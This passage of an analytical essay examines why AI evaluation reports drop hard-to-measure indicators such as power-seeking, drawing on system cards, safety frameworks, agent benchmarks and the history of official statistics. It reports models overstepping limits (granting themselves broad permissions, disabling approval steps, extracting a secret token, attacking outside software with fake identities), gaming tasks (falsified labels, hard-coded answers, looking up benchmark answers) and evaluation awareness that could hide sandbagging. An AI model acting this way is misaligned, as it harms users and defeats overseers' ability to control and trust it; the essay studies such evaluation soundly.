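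Defending a figure also takes effort, and some figures are easier to defend than others. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that institutions adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders can attack their judgement. Times Higher Education's *Histories of science friction* (1995) quotes him describing this as "a strategy of impersonality in response to their exposure to pressures from outside". Experts who aren't trusted enough to simply state their considered view need a procedure that a hostile reader can check.

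*Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) restated the argument, using the US Army Corps of Engineers as a main example. The Corps built dams and waterways, and friendly congressmen rarely looked closely at its estimates of the projects' benefits. A 1936 law then required the benefits of any flood-control project to exceed its costs. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked public competition, began to challenge the Corps's sampling methods, freight forecasts and interest rates at hearings. The Corps won most of these disputes but had to explain its methods in ever more detail.

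The Corps's dispute with the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, went worse. Both agencies wanted a project on the Kings River in California, but their methods of calculating benefits gave contradictory answers. Congress backed one agency, President Roosevelt backed the other, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Uniform rules seemed the only way to prevent another such fight, even though they reduced both agencies' independence. Porter also observes that some academic disciplines "sometimes narrowed" their subject matter to suit statistical methods.

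A committee of rival AI companies would face a similar problem. Its members could agree to count unsupported claims in a summary more easily than they could agree on how much access a job required. The committee might drop a measure that depends on judgement simply because no wording satisfies everyone.

Porter's critics disagree about how much the history proves. In Times Higher Education, the engineer Eric Laithwaite complained that historians collect facts and then invent a reason for them. He thought people had always used numbers to show that they had more sheep than their neighbours. His objection has some force, because a historian can find outside pressure behind almost any reform. But Porter does have contrasting cases. Hagendijk recounts that nineteenth-century British actuaries successfully resisted demands to make their criteria explicit, while twentieth-century American accountants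 failed. French engineers also kept their discretion, which Porter attributes to their secure position as an elite within a centralised state. These comparisons support Porter's argument, though the countries and periods differ in many other ways.

Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, "In Numbers We Trust", was warmer, but he noted that competing interests on both sides had manipulated the dam calculations, so rules had not removed judgement from them. In *The Sociology of Quantification*, Berman and Hirschman (2018) call Porter's book groundbreaking but say that the field it helped to inspire is still very far from having general claims. It would be rash to treat Porter's argument as a law for every organisation.

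Attacks do not always favour cheap measures either, since they made the Corps's calculations more elaborate and presumably more expensive. Applied to AI, Porter's account predicts that explicit measures will survive better than those that rely on judgement, whatever they measure. The power-seeking test by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, which a program scores, should last longer than SysAdmin, because a company could dispute the verdicts of SysAdmin's model judge. Even mechanical scores need some human correction. HAL's program gave one agent 77.8% on a test of reproducing scientific results, and manual checking raised the score to 95.5%.

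### Losses nobody wanted

If upkeep causes measures to disappear, they should disappear even where nobody gains from losing them. The models missing from METR's series are a good example, because METR exists to measure such models and says it tries to evaluate notable releases. But the series itself has survived, and it measures a capability.

The AI Index fits this view less well. Between 2025 and 2026, the chapter lost three of its five main benchmark scores (FACTS, SimpleQA and AIR-Bench), although a program can score all three. That is 60% in one edition, far above the 5% in the illustration. The report still covered hallucination because other tests of it were available.

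This suggests that the supply of replacements matters as much as the lifespan of each test. Suppose a figure for a property has a 25% chance of disappearing between editions, and a missing figure has a chance *s* of returning in the next one. In the long run, the property will have a figure in s ÷ (s + 0.25) of editions. That is 78% of editions if *s* is 90%, because many groups make such tests, and 29% if *s* is 10%. Cost reduces the supply of tests as well as their survival, so the upkeep view can explain the AI Index, but only if it accounts for both.

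Attrition still can't explain why the three public series never had a regular power-seeking figure. A better explanation is what the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry calls "data inertia". In Berman and Hirschman's summary, Merry found that people designing global human-rights indicators could collect little new data, so existing data limited what they could measure. The AI Index's editors are in a similar position because they also rely on other people's data.

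The upkeep view also predicts that more measures will be dropped after budget cuts. AI series are too young to test this properly, but statistical surveys and disease surveillance have been through such cuts. Reporting of AI's environmental impact has declined even though it is easy to record, which is evidence that upkeep is not the whole explanation.

### When language models do the testing

Automated testing could weaken the whole argument. Kapoor and Stroebl used language models to inspect the logs of agents doing ordinary benchmark tasks, and found that some agents searched online for the benchmark's answers and others misused credit cards while booking flights. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes an automated analysis of 2,184 HAL runs. In one, DeepSeek V3 had to reproduce a paper's results, failed to open a file, and gave a hard-coded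 value as its answer. The team had already paid for these runs to measure capability, so it only had to analyze the logs to get evidence about propensities.

Dedicated tests may be affordable too. HAL's runs cost about $1.84 each on average. At that price, the roughly 1,800 runs needed to measure a 5% power-seeking rate to within one percentage point would cost about $3,400 per model, or $23,500 for the seven models in an AI Index table. At SWE-bench Verified's per-task prices, they would cost from $146 to $58,400 per model.

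Prices change quickly in both directions. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the price of near-frontier performance had fallen by a factor of two to three in eight days. In September, it put the price of OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra matched a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, at about 40% of the cost per task.

The cost of human checking has not fallen as fast. METR uses language models to flag suspicious runs, but several people still review those runs. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that model judges add uncertainty when nobody checks them against human or task-based evidence, and SysAdmin needed human reviewers to catch its judge's false alarms. Replacing a judge with a better one can also cause a series break, because the new judge may score the same behaviour differently.

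Automation therefore helps most with making measures affordable and less with comparability, access or disputes. If it reduced the chance of losing each costly measure from 25% to 10% per edition, about 3.0 of the original five would survive five editions instead of 1.2, and they would make up 43% of the programme instead of 23%. If power-seeking tests came to cost as little to run and check as hallucination tests, and regular reports still left them out, upkeep could no longer explain the omission.

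## The view that testing of propensities has moved, not shrunk

Regular public reports may also leave out power-seeking because others already cover it. The editors of a yearly index have little reason to run long agent tests if developers, government institutes and specialist firms can run them better. Those testers can examine a model before its release and sometimes read the reasoning it writes before acting. Researchers have published this work elsewhere, so its absence from the index doesn't show that the field has lost interest.

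People who hold this view also defend dropping measures. They argue that a programme improves when it retires a saturated test and spends the money on a better one, even if it looks narrower by a count of its indicators.

### Inside one system card

The best evidence for this view is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September. It has one set of hallucination tests, based on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. It also has at least eight tests of whether the model oversteps its instructions or deceives people, plus assessments by two outside bodies. OpenAI ran its tests on Astra and on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the results were:

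| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Trying to get round a safety monitor's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings | Working around a barrier such as an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | Attacking a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Workplace tasks | Causing harm such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Message board | Following improper instructions found there | 52% | 0% |
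| Replayed coding work | Serious overreach that a user would not expect | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Most of these tests deliberately tempt the model, so their rates don't describe ordinary use. The last one comes closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, kept each conversation as it was up to the final turn, and let each model continue from there while another language model simulated the tools. A monitor then graded the behaviour for severity and flagged 73 serious cases for Sol and 34 for Astra.

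Some of Astra's 34 cases fit the definition of power-seeking closely. When a user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, Astra gave the helper every available permission across three connected systems and turned off the approval step. When another user asked about duplicate notifications, Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI counts these cases together with others, such as deleting data without approval, so the card has no separate power-seeking rate. Still, the card covers propensities as well as hallucination.

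### From GPT-4 to the cards of 2026

OpenAI was already interested in power-seeking in 2023, when it let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources. The group found the model ineffective at both. The test mainly measured capability, although OpenAI's documentation discussed it as a matter of power-seeking.

Later tests looked more directly at what models tend to do. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, checked models for covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to a task. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* describes these actions as a measurable proxy for scheming, or pursuing hidden goals while appearing cooperative. According to AI News, the tests covered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and OpenAI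 put updated results in its GPT-5 system card.

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a "wide-ranging alignment assessment". *Section 4a*, which summarises it, lists an automated audit of the model's behaviour, external testing, and case studies of destructive actions and honesty. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic published an overall level of misaligned behaviour, which includes deceiving users and helping them do harm.

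| Release | Propensities tested | Match with earlier method | Comparable number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Self-replication and gathering resources, mainly as abilities | No earlier test | None |
| OpenAI o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 (2025) | Covert actions | Results updated for GPT-5 | Within this group of models |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Bypassing restrictions, deception, overreach, contact with other agents | Many new or expanded tests | With GPT-5.6 Sol |
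| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Reward hacking, destructive actions, dishonesty | Automated audit | Ranking against earlier Claude models |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Deception, cooperation with misuse | Automated assessment | Overall level, set beside earlier models |

Anthropic has come closer to publishing a series. In the June card, it rates Mythos 5 about level with Opus 4.8, a little worse than Mythos Preview, and better than every other earlier Claude model, so readers can compare its models across several releases. But an overall score can stay the same while its parts move in opposite directions, for example if a new model helped fewer criminals but took more unneeded permissions.

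A model can also misbehave less and still be more dangerous. In a passage quoted in *Section 4a*, Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin, but says it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models so far. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

OpenAI has changed its alignment measures too often for the figures to form a series. It raised the number of misalignment categories it tracks from 6 to 11 and renamed one measure from "undermining evaluation validity" to "oversight gaming". Six days after publishing the Astra card, it removed a plot comparing metrics in the alignment section because it was causing confusion. By 22 September it had also updated some of the alignment tests. It then added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, which is a sensible way to link the old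 and new figures.

Some tests seem to have been retired as part of the sensible maintenance that sceptics defend. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which attackers try to hijack a model with hidden text, because recent models had saturated them. It maintained its coverage of prompt injection by replacing them with attacks written by an automated attacker and adding an external benchmark of 1,810 attacks, on which Astra still failed.

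### What companies added to and removed from their frameworks

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Companies usually explain the changes between versions, so frameworks can show that a company deliberately narrowed what it tests for, which a missing test result cannot show.

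The main changes appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which summarizes Google DeepMind's revisions. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company meets new legal requirements.

| Company and date | Change | Reason given |
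|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Autonomous replication prompts further testing instead of automatic safeguards | At the level first set, it did not warrant the stricter safeguards |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Adds the ability to speed up AI research | Progress could outpace evaluation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Removes persuasion | Outside its definition of severe harm; needs remedies across society |
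| OpenAI, April 2025 | Splits model autonomy, tracking only self-improvement | Threat models for the other parts are immature |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Moves nuclear and radiological threats to research | Full study requires classified information |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation | Builds on its research into how AI manipulates people |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Extends its rules on misalignment | Models able to accelerate AI research might act without direction |
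| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Adds lower warning levels in some areas | To find less extreme risks sooner |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Lists manipulation and loss of control in its legal framework | European and Californian rules |

Persuasion is the clearest case of a company dropping an indicator that worked. In its first framework, OpenAI graded persuasion on a scale from low to critical, alongside cybersecurity, weapons threats and model autonomy. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had already risen to "medium" on that scale when the company stopped evaluating persuasion.

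OpenAI's explanation, which applies the sceptics' view to a single risk, was that persuasion did not meet its framework's criteria for severity. The framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said OpenAI would handle persuasion through rules for its models, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

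In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found only one criterion that could technically exclude persuasion, the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. He objected that persuasion could become impossible to stop or undo. Google DeepMind evidently judged the danger differently from OpenAI, since it added manipulation five months after OpenAI removed persuasion.

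OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* counts against the idea that the company simply measured persuasion somewhere else. OpenAI had graded persuasion in its first framework, but when manipulation returned as a category in the later one, it had no graded levels like those for cyber-attacks and weapons. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. Monitoring may well be the better way to catch an influence campaign, but it does not replace a figure that outsiders could have compared from one model to the next.

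The change most closely related to power-seeking attracted less attention. OpenAI's old autonomy category included a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI moved these abilities to a list of research topics, which it studies but does not have to measure at each major release. Under the 2025 framework, it tracks a danger only if it can build or adopt an evaluation that closely follows the potential for harm. OpenAI thus made difficulty of measurement a formal reason to leave a danger off the main list.

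Anthropic had also demoted a similar capability, autonomous replication, six months earlier, but for a different reason. It still had a way to test for it, but decided that the level it had first chosen was not dangerous enough to require stricter safeguards.

But frameworks mostly list capabilities, so they are a poor guide to work on propensities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the 2025 version for prominently including risks from misaligned models inside the company, where the old version had a single sentence on alignment. Anthropic's July 2026 policy covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and commits the company to describing its models' propensities in regular Risk Reports. OpenAI demoted replication in 2025, yet its system card a year later contained more tests of overreach than any earlier framework had required.

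### When testers decline to conclude

Some of the testing that moved to specialists was inconclusive. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and could read the model's reasoning for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo declined to treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment, because of the short testing period and the model's frequent remarks about being tested.

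Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it compared those remarks with the older GPT-5.5's instead. At the same reasoning setting, 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's contained mentions of being evaluated. Because Apollo compared Astra's misbehaviour with Sol's but its test awareness with GPT-5.5's, nobody can use the second comparison to adjust the first.

Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". This is just as much a problem for anyone who wants a reliable series of results, because a specialist can test the right property and still be unable to interpret a good score.

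Elsewhere, staff judgement has replaced fixed tests. Until October 2024, Anthropic specified in advance which evaluations would show whether a model had reached a dangerous level. It then began asking staff to argue, from all the evidence, that a model was still far enough from that level. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

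Anthropic also relaxed its testing schedule, from every three months to every six months or after a fourfold increase in effective compute, because the shorter interval had forced teams to repeat evaluations instead of improving them. This is an unusually direct example of recurring tests taking time away from work on better measurement.

The problem continued, and Anthropic (2026) explained its next major rewrite partly by saying that evaluation science could not give definitive answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

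Anthropic now publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. A good argument can include evidence that a score would leave out. But two arguments written six months apart are harder to compare than two rates, especially if the staff who wrote them emphasised different evidence.

### What the British institute publishes

A government institute could supply the continuity that companies lack, because it can run the same test on models from rival developers. Some of the work that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published or helped to publish in 2025 and 2026 falls into these groups:

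| What the work tests | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capability | RepliBench, on whether agents can copy themselves; cyber tasks under different computing limits; how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning |
| Safeguards | AgentHarm, on whether agents carry out harmful requests |
| Propensity | The study of 23 models by Järviniemi and colleagues; sabotage of AI safety research; attacks on outside software projects by Astra |

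These are examples, so the number in each row says nothing about how the institute divides its budget.

The sabotage tests come closest to a recurring series. AISI had documented them before it ran them on Astra, and it found no unprompted sabotage. The test of attacks on outside software was new. The 23-model study helps readers compare models and choose between them, but it won't be part of a series until somebody repeats it.

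### Six benchmarks in sandboxes

Academic benchmarks also support the claim that interest in propensities has grown. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. It identifies six centred on autonomy and control, a category that includes acquiring resources, resisting shutdown and undermining oversight, and all six date from 2025 or 2026.

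None of the 40 tests was designed mainly to test actions driven by hallucination, such as sending an email to a recipient the model invented. This is nearly the reverse of the public series, which publish hallucination rates and leave out power-seeking. Researchers who build agent tests evidently don't always choose what is easiest to score.

Li and colleagues classify only three of the six autonomy benchmarks as directly testing a model's dispositions. RepliBench, for example, tests whether an agent can replicate itself, but provides little evidence of whether it would try. Only one of the six had passed peer review by early 2026.

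All six also run in sandboxes, which in this taxonomy are isolated environments with real or imitation tools. A more realistic test might give an agent ordinary software in a sealed container, or access to live services. Li and colleagues found higher rates of unsafe behaviour on more realistic benchmarks than on less realistic ones testing similar risks. If the same holds for power-seeking, the rates measured in sandboxes are too low. But testers have good reason not to give open internet access to a model that might copy itself.

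Different benchmarks also rank models differently. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found no statistical evidence that the rankings agreed. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.10. An editor therefore could not replace one agent test with another and continue the same line on a chart. None of the four was an autonomy benchmark, so the result does not show that power-seeking tests disagree to the same extent.

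### Linking one card to the next

If every developer compares its new model with the last one, a reader might hope to link the comparisons into a series. Suppose OpenAI's next card shows that Astra's successor misbehaves half as often as Astra on a new set of tests. To compare the successor with Sol, the reader would multiply two ratios:

successor ÷ Sol = (successor ÷ Astra) × (Astra ÷ Sol)

This works only if the second ratio is about the same on every test, and it isn't. Astra's failure rate was 0.47 times Sol's in the replayed coding work, 0.30 in the warnings test, 0.18 in the workplace tasks, and 0.005 in Apollo's labelling task. In three of OpenAI's tests it was zero. Depending on the test, the reader would conclude that the successor misbehaves about 0.24 or about 0.0024 times as often as Sol.

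More tests would not solve this, because even a dozen new evaluations with each release would only allow reliable comparisons between neighbouring models. To compare the first model reliably with the fourth, OpenAI would have to keep at least one test unchanged or run several older models on each new test. Anthropic seems to do something closer to this with its automated assessment.

The sceptics are right that there is far more testing of propensities than a reader of the AI Index would expect. But this testing did not move from the three public series, which never had a regular power-seeking figure. It developed separately, mostly in forms that allow only one or two comparisons. OpenAI also dropped persuasion and stopped formally tracking replication. More tests of overreach do not make up for these losses, because they measure something else.

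### What a fixed series would have missed

Defenders of one-off investigations can reply that comparability matters less when the danger keeps changing. AISI wrote its new test for Astra after models had attacked real open-source software projects. It gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra tried to attack outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Some attempts involved fake identities and harmless contributions intended to win developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs.

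OpenAI's honeypot test also used difficult hacking problems and checked whether Astra would leave its assigned target. The attack rate in that test was zero. A yearly report that used only the honeypot would have recorded a perfect score and missed the attacks AISI found. Those attacks are harder to interpret, however, because Astra often suspected that AISI's environment was simulated.

A test of a propensity that a model can hide or learn to suppress may also be more useful when it is new. OpenAI wrote its auto-review and warnings tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model could not have learned to pass them. If a test stays the same for five years, developers have five years to train against it, deliberately or by accident.

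These are strong reasons to keep funding investigations, but an investigation happens only if somebody decides to run it and a developer grants access. If nobody repeats AISI's test next year, readers won't be able to tell whether the attacks stopped. Even now they can't tell whether Astra was better or worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because AISI's findings in the card include no rate for an earlier model. Sol was available for that comparison, since OpenAI ran it on its own tests for the same card.

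## Official statistics: how hard-to-measure indicators were dropped, redefined or kept

Government statisticians have published hard-to-measure indicators for much longer than AI evaluators have, and they often recorded why they changed or dropped one. Their records help show whether an indicator was dropped because it was invalid, because someone benefited from its removal, or because it cost too much. They also help show who made the decision and why other indicators were kept.

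Each explanation predicts different answers:

| Explanation | Why a hard indicator leaves | Who decides | What keeps the survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement is too weak | Experts find a fault they can't repair | Technical committees | A method that works |
| Incentives favour easy measures | Somebody benefits from its absence | People whom the figure embarrasses, or who pay for it | Users with money or influence |
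| Upkeep is too costly | Nobody can afford another edition | Budget officials | Low cost or protected funding |
| The work has moved | Another publisher does it better | Editors and statisticians | A new home elsewhere |

If attrition works as the upkeep view supposes, expensive indicators should also be the first to go when budgets shrink.

### Wanting a job and looking for one

In the worst years of the Great Depression, nobody knew how many Americans were unemployed. Earlier censuses had recorded whether people had an occupation, regardless of whether they were working at the time (Bregger, 1984, *The Current Population Survey*). In 1940 the government began a monthly household survey, now called the Current Population Survey, that classified people by what they were doing in a particular week. People with a job counted as employed, people looking for one counted as unemployed, and everyone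 else was outside the labour force.

That scheme had no obvious place for *discouraged workers*, who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them. Until 1967, statisticians counted them as unemployed if they mentioned this unprompted. According to *Implementing the Levitan Commission's Recommendations* (1985), some critics thought the unemployment figure was too high because it included people who were barely willing to take a job. Others thought it was too low because it left out people who would have looked for work if they had expected to find any.

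A presidential committee under the economist Robert Gordon reviewed the unemployment figures in 1962 and preferred measuring behaviour to attitudes, writing that "reliance on subjective attitudes and volunteered information should be minimized". From 1967, people counted as unemployed only if they were available for work and had taken at least one specific step in the previous four weeks to find it. Bregger explains that officials required a specific step to avoid "state of mind" situations.

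People who had given up looking for work therefore no longer counted as unemployed, although statisticians did not think this changed the total much. The committee also wanted to know more about people outside the labour force, so from 1967 interviewers asked some of them whether they wanted a job and why they weren't looking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published a separate count of discouraged workers every quarter.

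A second commission, chaired by Sar Levitan, criticised that indicator in 1979. According to *Persons outside the labor force who want a job* (Castillo, 1998), the commission found it too subjective, because people could say they wanted a job without specifying the terms they would accept. It also found the definition arbitrary, because statisticians inferred whether people were available from their reasons for not looking. The commission wanted to count only those who had searched fairly recently. The Secretary of Labor accepted this in 1981, but BLS had no money to test the new questions, so the old definition lasted until 1994. Here a shortage of money kept a hard-to-measure indicator in use, although shortages are expected to lead agencies to drop such indicators.

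Since 1994, discouraged workers have had to be available for a job and to have looked for one within the past year. The count fell sharply:

| Source of the count | Discouraged workers |
|---|---|
| Old survey, 1993 average | 1,127,000 |
| New survey run alongside it, 1993 average | 424,000 |
| Published figure, first quarter of 1994 | 541,000 |

The first two figures come from Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb, in *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*, and the third from an encyclopedia entry, *Discouraged Workers*. The two surveys' counts for 1993 differ by 62%. Cohany and colleagues attribute most of that difference to the change in definition and the rest to other changes in the questionnaire. The trial survey's sample was only a fifth the size of the main survey's, so its count of such a small group was also fairly imprecise.

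BLS took unusual care over this series break. It ran the new survey alongside the old one for 18 months, on about 12,000 households a month. After the switch, as Polivka and Miller describe, it ran a second phase with the old questionnaire so that researchers could compare the methods in both directions. Official statistics are a poor guide for AI in this respect, because the labour market of 1993 changed little over 18 months, whereas a developer may release and replace several models in that time.

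### Did the tighter definition measure anything better?

Castillo tested the new definition by following people for a year. Of those who were discouraged workers in 1994, 45% were in the labour force in 1995, compared with 72% of the unemployed. The share was 49% among people who had also searched in the past year but had stopped for other reasons, such as childcare or transport.

This looks like poor predictive validity, and it supports the Gordon Committee's preference for behaviour, since searching for a job predicted having one much better than wanting one did. But Castillo suggests that the figure may be low because people overstate their wish to work, which is the respectable answer, or because they face obstacles serious enough to keep them discouraged for a long time. The low figure counts against the indicator if it is meant to measure the supply of labour ready for hire, but not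 if it is meant to measure hardship, because people still shut out of work a year later are the people it should find.

After the 1994 redesign, the survey still asked about states of mind. Interviewers began asking part-time workers directly whether they wanted full-time work, which statisticians had previously inferred. Mainly because of that question, the survey counted far fewer of those who usually worked part time as doing so involuntarily. Together with other changes, this reduced the total number counted as working part time for economic reasons from 6.3 million to 5.0 million. Statisticians evidently accepted a question about what people wanted, as long as interviewers asked everyone concerned in the same words.

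The measurement view explains this case best. Two expert commissions published their objections, and BLS tested the changes before adopting them. A government might welcome a smaller count of discouraged workers, but the first estimates for 1993 suggested that the same redesign would raise the unemployment rate from 6.8% to 7.3%. BLS later found some of those estimates inaccurate, but it went ahead with the redesign while the change still looked politically unwelcome.

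BLS also kept the indicator. Since 1994, interviewers have asked the whole sample the questions instead of a quarter of it, so BLS can publish the count monthly. BLS also publishes several alternatives to the official unemployment rate. It introduced these alternatives in the 1970s and revised them in 1995. According to *Measures of labor underutilization from the Current Population Survey*, they show very similar patterns over the business cycle. HELM's developers had dropped their robustness and fairness scores partly because those scores moved closely with accuracy, but BLS kept its alternatives, which would let readers see if the measures ever diverged.

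### Three volumes of social indicators

In the 1960s some American social scientists wanted the government to report on society as regularly as it reported on the economy. A federal report, published on the last day of Lyndon Johnson's presidency in 1969, called for an annual social report, and Senator Walter Mondale proposed a Council of Social Advisers to write it. Congress never created the council. The government instead published tables on 11 topics, from public safety to the use of leisure time, in a series that began with the Office of Management and Budget's *Social indicators* (1973). A new volume was supposed to appear every three years, but the series ended with the third in 1980.

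The people closest to the work thought measurement was part of the problem. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* describes the objections of Eleanor Bernert Sheldon, who led the Social Science Research Council for most of the 1970s. She argued that social goals were more ambiguous than economic ones and had weaker theory behind them, so researchers should gather better data before anyone used it to guide policy. Denis Johnston, who oversaw the second and third volumes, partly blamed how poorly descriptive statistics explain social change. In his retrospective *Some Reflections on the United States*, Johnston (1989) recalled that the movement had wanted better measures and more data collection as well as better reporting.

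Political pressure within the Nixon administration had also made the volumes less useful by turning them into neutral chartbooks, with many facts and no interpretation. They would have been little help to an official who wanted to know whether a programme was working. By 1980 the volumes had few influential defenders, and the incoming administration relied less on social data of this kind.

An encyclopedia entry, *Social Indicators*, adds budget deficits to the causes. That is plausible, but the surviving lists of cuts don't confirm it. Miller (1982), in *COSSA Legislative Report*, reproduced the Census Bureau's own list from January 1982, which is detailed enough to mention stocks of green coffee but does not name the social indicators volumes. The longer inventory in *Status Of The Statistical Community After Sustaining Budget Reductions* (1984), a study by Congress's auditors, the GAO,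 does not name them either. These omissions are only weak evidence against the claim, because the next volume was not due until about 1983 and may never have had a budget to cut.

Difficulty of measurement alone cannot explain why the American reports ended. Britain had published *Social Trends* every year since 1970, and the Netherlands and West Germany also produced regular social reports. All were still being published in the late 1990s, although their statisticians faced the same ambiguous goals and had no better theory. *Social Indicators* points out that the United States, unlike these countries, had no central statistical office responsible for coordinating such work.

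Much of the data survived in other publications. The government still ran its surveys of crime victims and housing, which had begun partly because of the movement, and separate agencies issued yearly reports on health and education. This supports the idea that work can move elsewhere rather than disappear. But readers lost the single volume that put crime, health and leisure side by side, and demand for one returned. In 2003 the GAO held a forum on how the United States might measure its national performance (GAO 2003).

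The series most likely ended because too few powerful people needed it, after political pressure had removed the interpretation that might have made it useful. The difficulty of measurement also contributed, and cost may have too.

### Valuing a hospital by what it spends

A country's national accounts add up the value of what it produces. Statisticians can value bread by its price, but state hospitals and schools usually charge nothing. For decades, statisticians usually assumed that the output of a public service was worth what the government spent on it. If a hospital hired 5% more staff, its measured output rose by 5%, even if it treated no more patients.

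This proxy was cheap and consistent, but it made one important property impossible to measure. Productivity is output divided by inputs:

productivity growth ≈ growth in output − growth in inputs

When statisticians define output growth as equal to input growth, measured productivity growth is always zero. A service that wasted all its extra money would therefore show the same productivity growth as one that used it well.

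In 1998, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) began replacing the convention with counts of activities such as treatments and pupils. But simple counts missed changes in quality. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients in each of two years, and the number who survive rises from 900 to 945. A count of treatments shows no growth, although 5% more patients survived. But crediting the hospital with the whole improvement would be wrong if patients also arrived healthier in the second year.

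The economist Tony Atkinson reviewed how to measure government output at the request of the head of ONS and reported in January 2005. The Atkinson Review recommended measuring what a service itself adds to outcomes, and adjusting counts of activity for quality. ONS set up a centre for this work and later used evidence such as exam results and survival after treatment. For defence, where nobody can count the wars deterred, it kept the old convention of treating output as equal to inputs.

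In this case a hard-to-measure indicator replaced an easy-to-measure one, which none of the explanations in the table would predict. Incentives still help to explain it. Public spending was rising quickly, and both ministers and their critics had reason to care what the money had bought. An indicator that showed zero productivity growth whatever happened was no use to either side. The review also let ONS improve the figures service by service and keep the proxy where it had nothing better, which avoided an all-or-nothing choice.

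### A waiting list for indicators without a method

In 2015 the members of the United Nations adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals with 169 targets, many of which nobody knew how to measure. The UN's expert group on the indicators did not leave those targets blank. It published a list of indicators and sorted them into three tiers:

- **Tier I** had an agreed method, and at least half of the countries concerned in each region regularly produced the data.
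- **Tier II** had an agreed method, but too few countries produced the data.
- **Tier III** had no internationally agreed method yet.

Each indicator had a custodian, usually an international agency, and custodians of Tier III indicators had to submit plans for developing a method. The classification changed greatly in just over three years:

| Classification | April 2017 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
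| Tier I | 82 | 123 |
| Tier II | 61 | 106 |
| Tier III | 84 | 0 |
| Different tiers for different parts | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 232 | 231 |

Most indicators left Tier III because they gained a method, some of them perhaps after a change of wording. The UN's 2020 review made 36 major changes to the list: it replaced 14 indicators, revised eight, added eight and deleted six. Even if all 20 of the replaced and deleted indicators came from Tier III, about 64 of its original 84, or roughly three-quarters, gained a method.

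An indicator could have an agreed method and still lack data in some countries. Tier II, which holds such indicators, grew from 61 to 106. Some deletions also left gaps. One target is to help the poorest countries construct sustainable buildings from local materials. The UN deleted its indicator without finding a replacement, and asked statisticians to propose one for the next review in 2025.

The Tier III indicators were hard to measure, as the measurement view holds, but the difficulty was mostly temporary once someone was responsible for solving it. Only a public review could drop an indicator, so its custodian could not quietly let it lapse. Governments had also committed to the targets before anyone knew how to measure them, an advantage that most hard-to-measure indicators lack.

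### The crime figures that lost their quality mark

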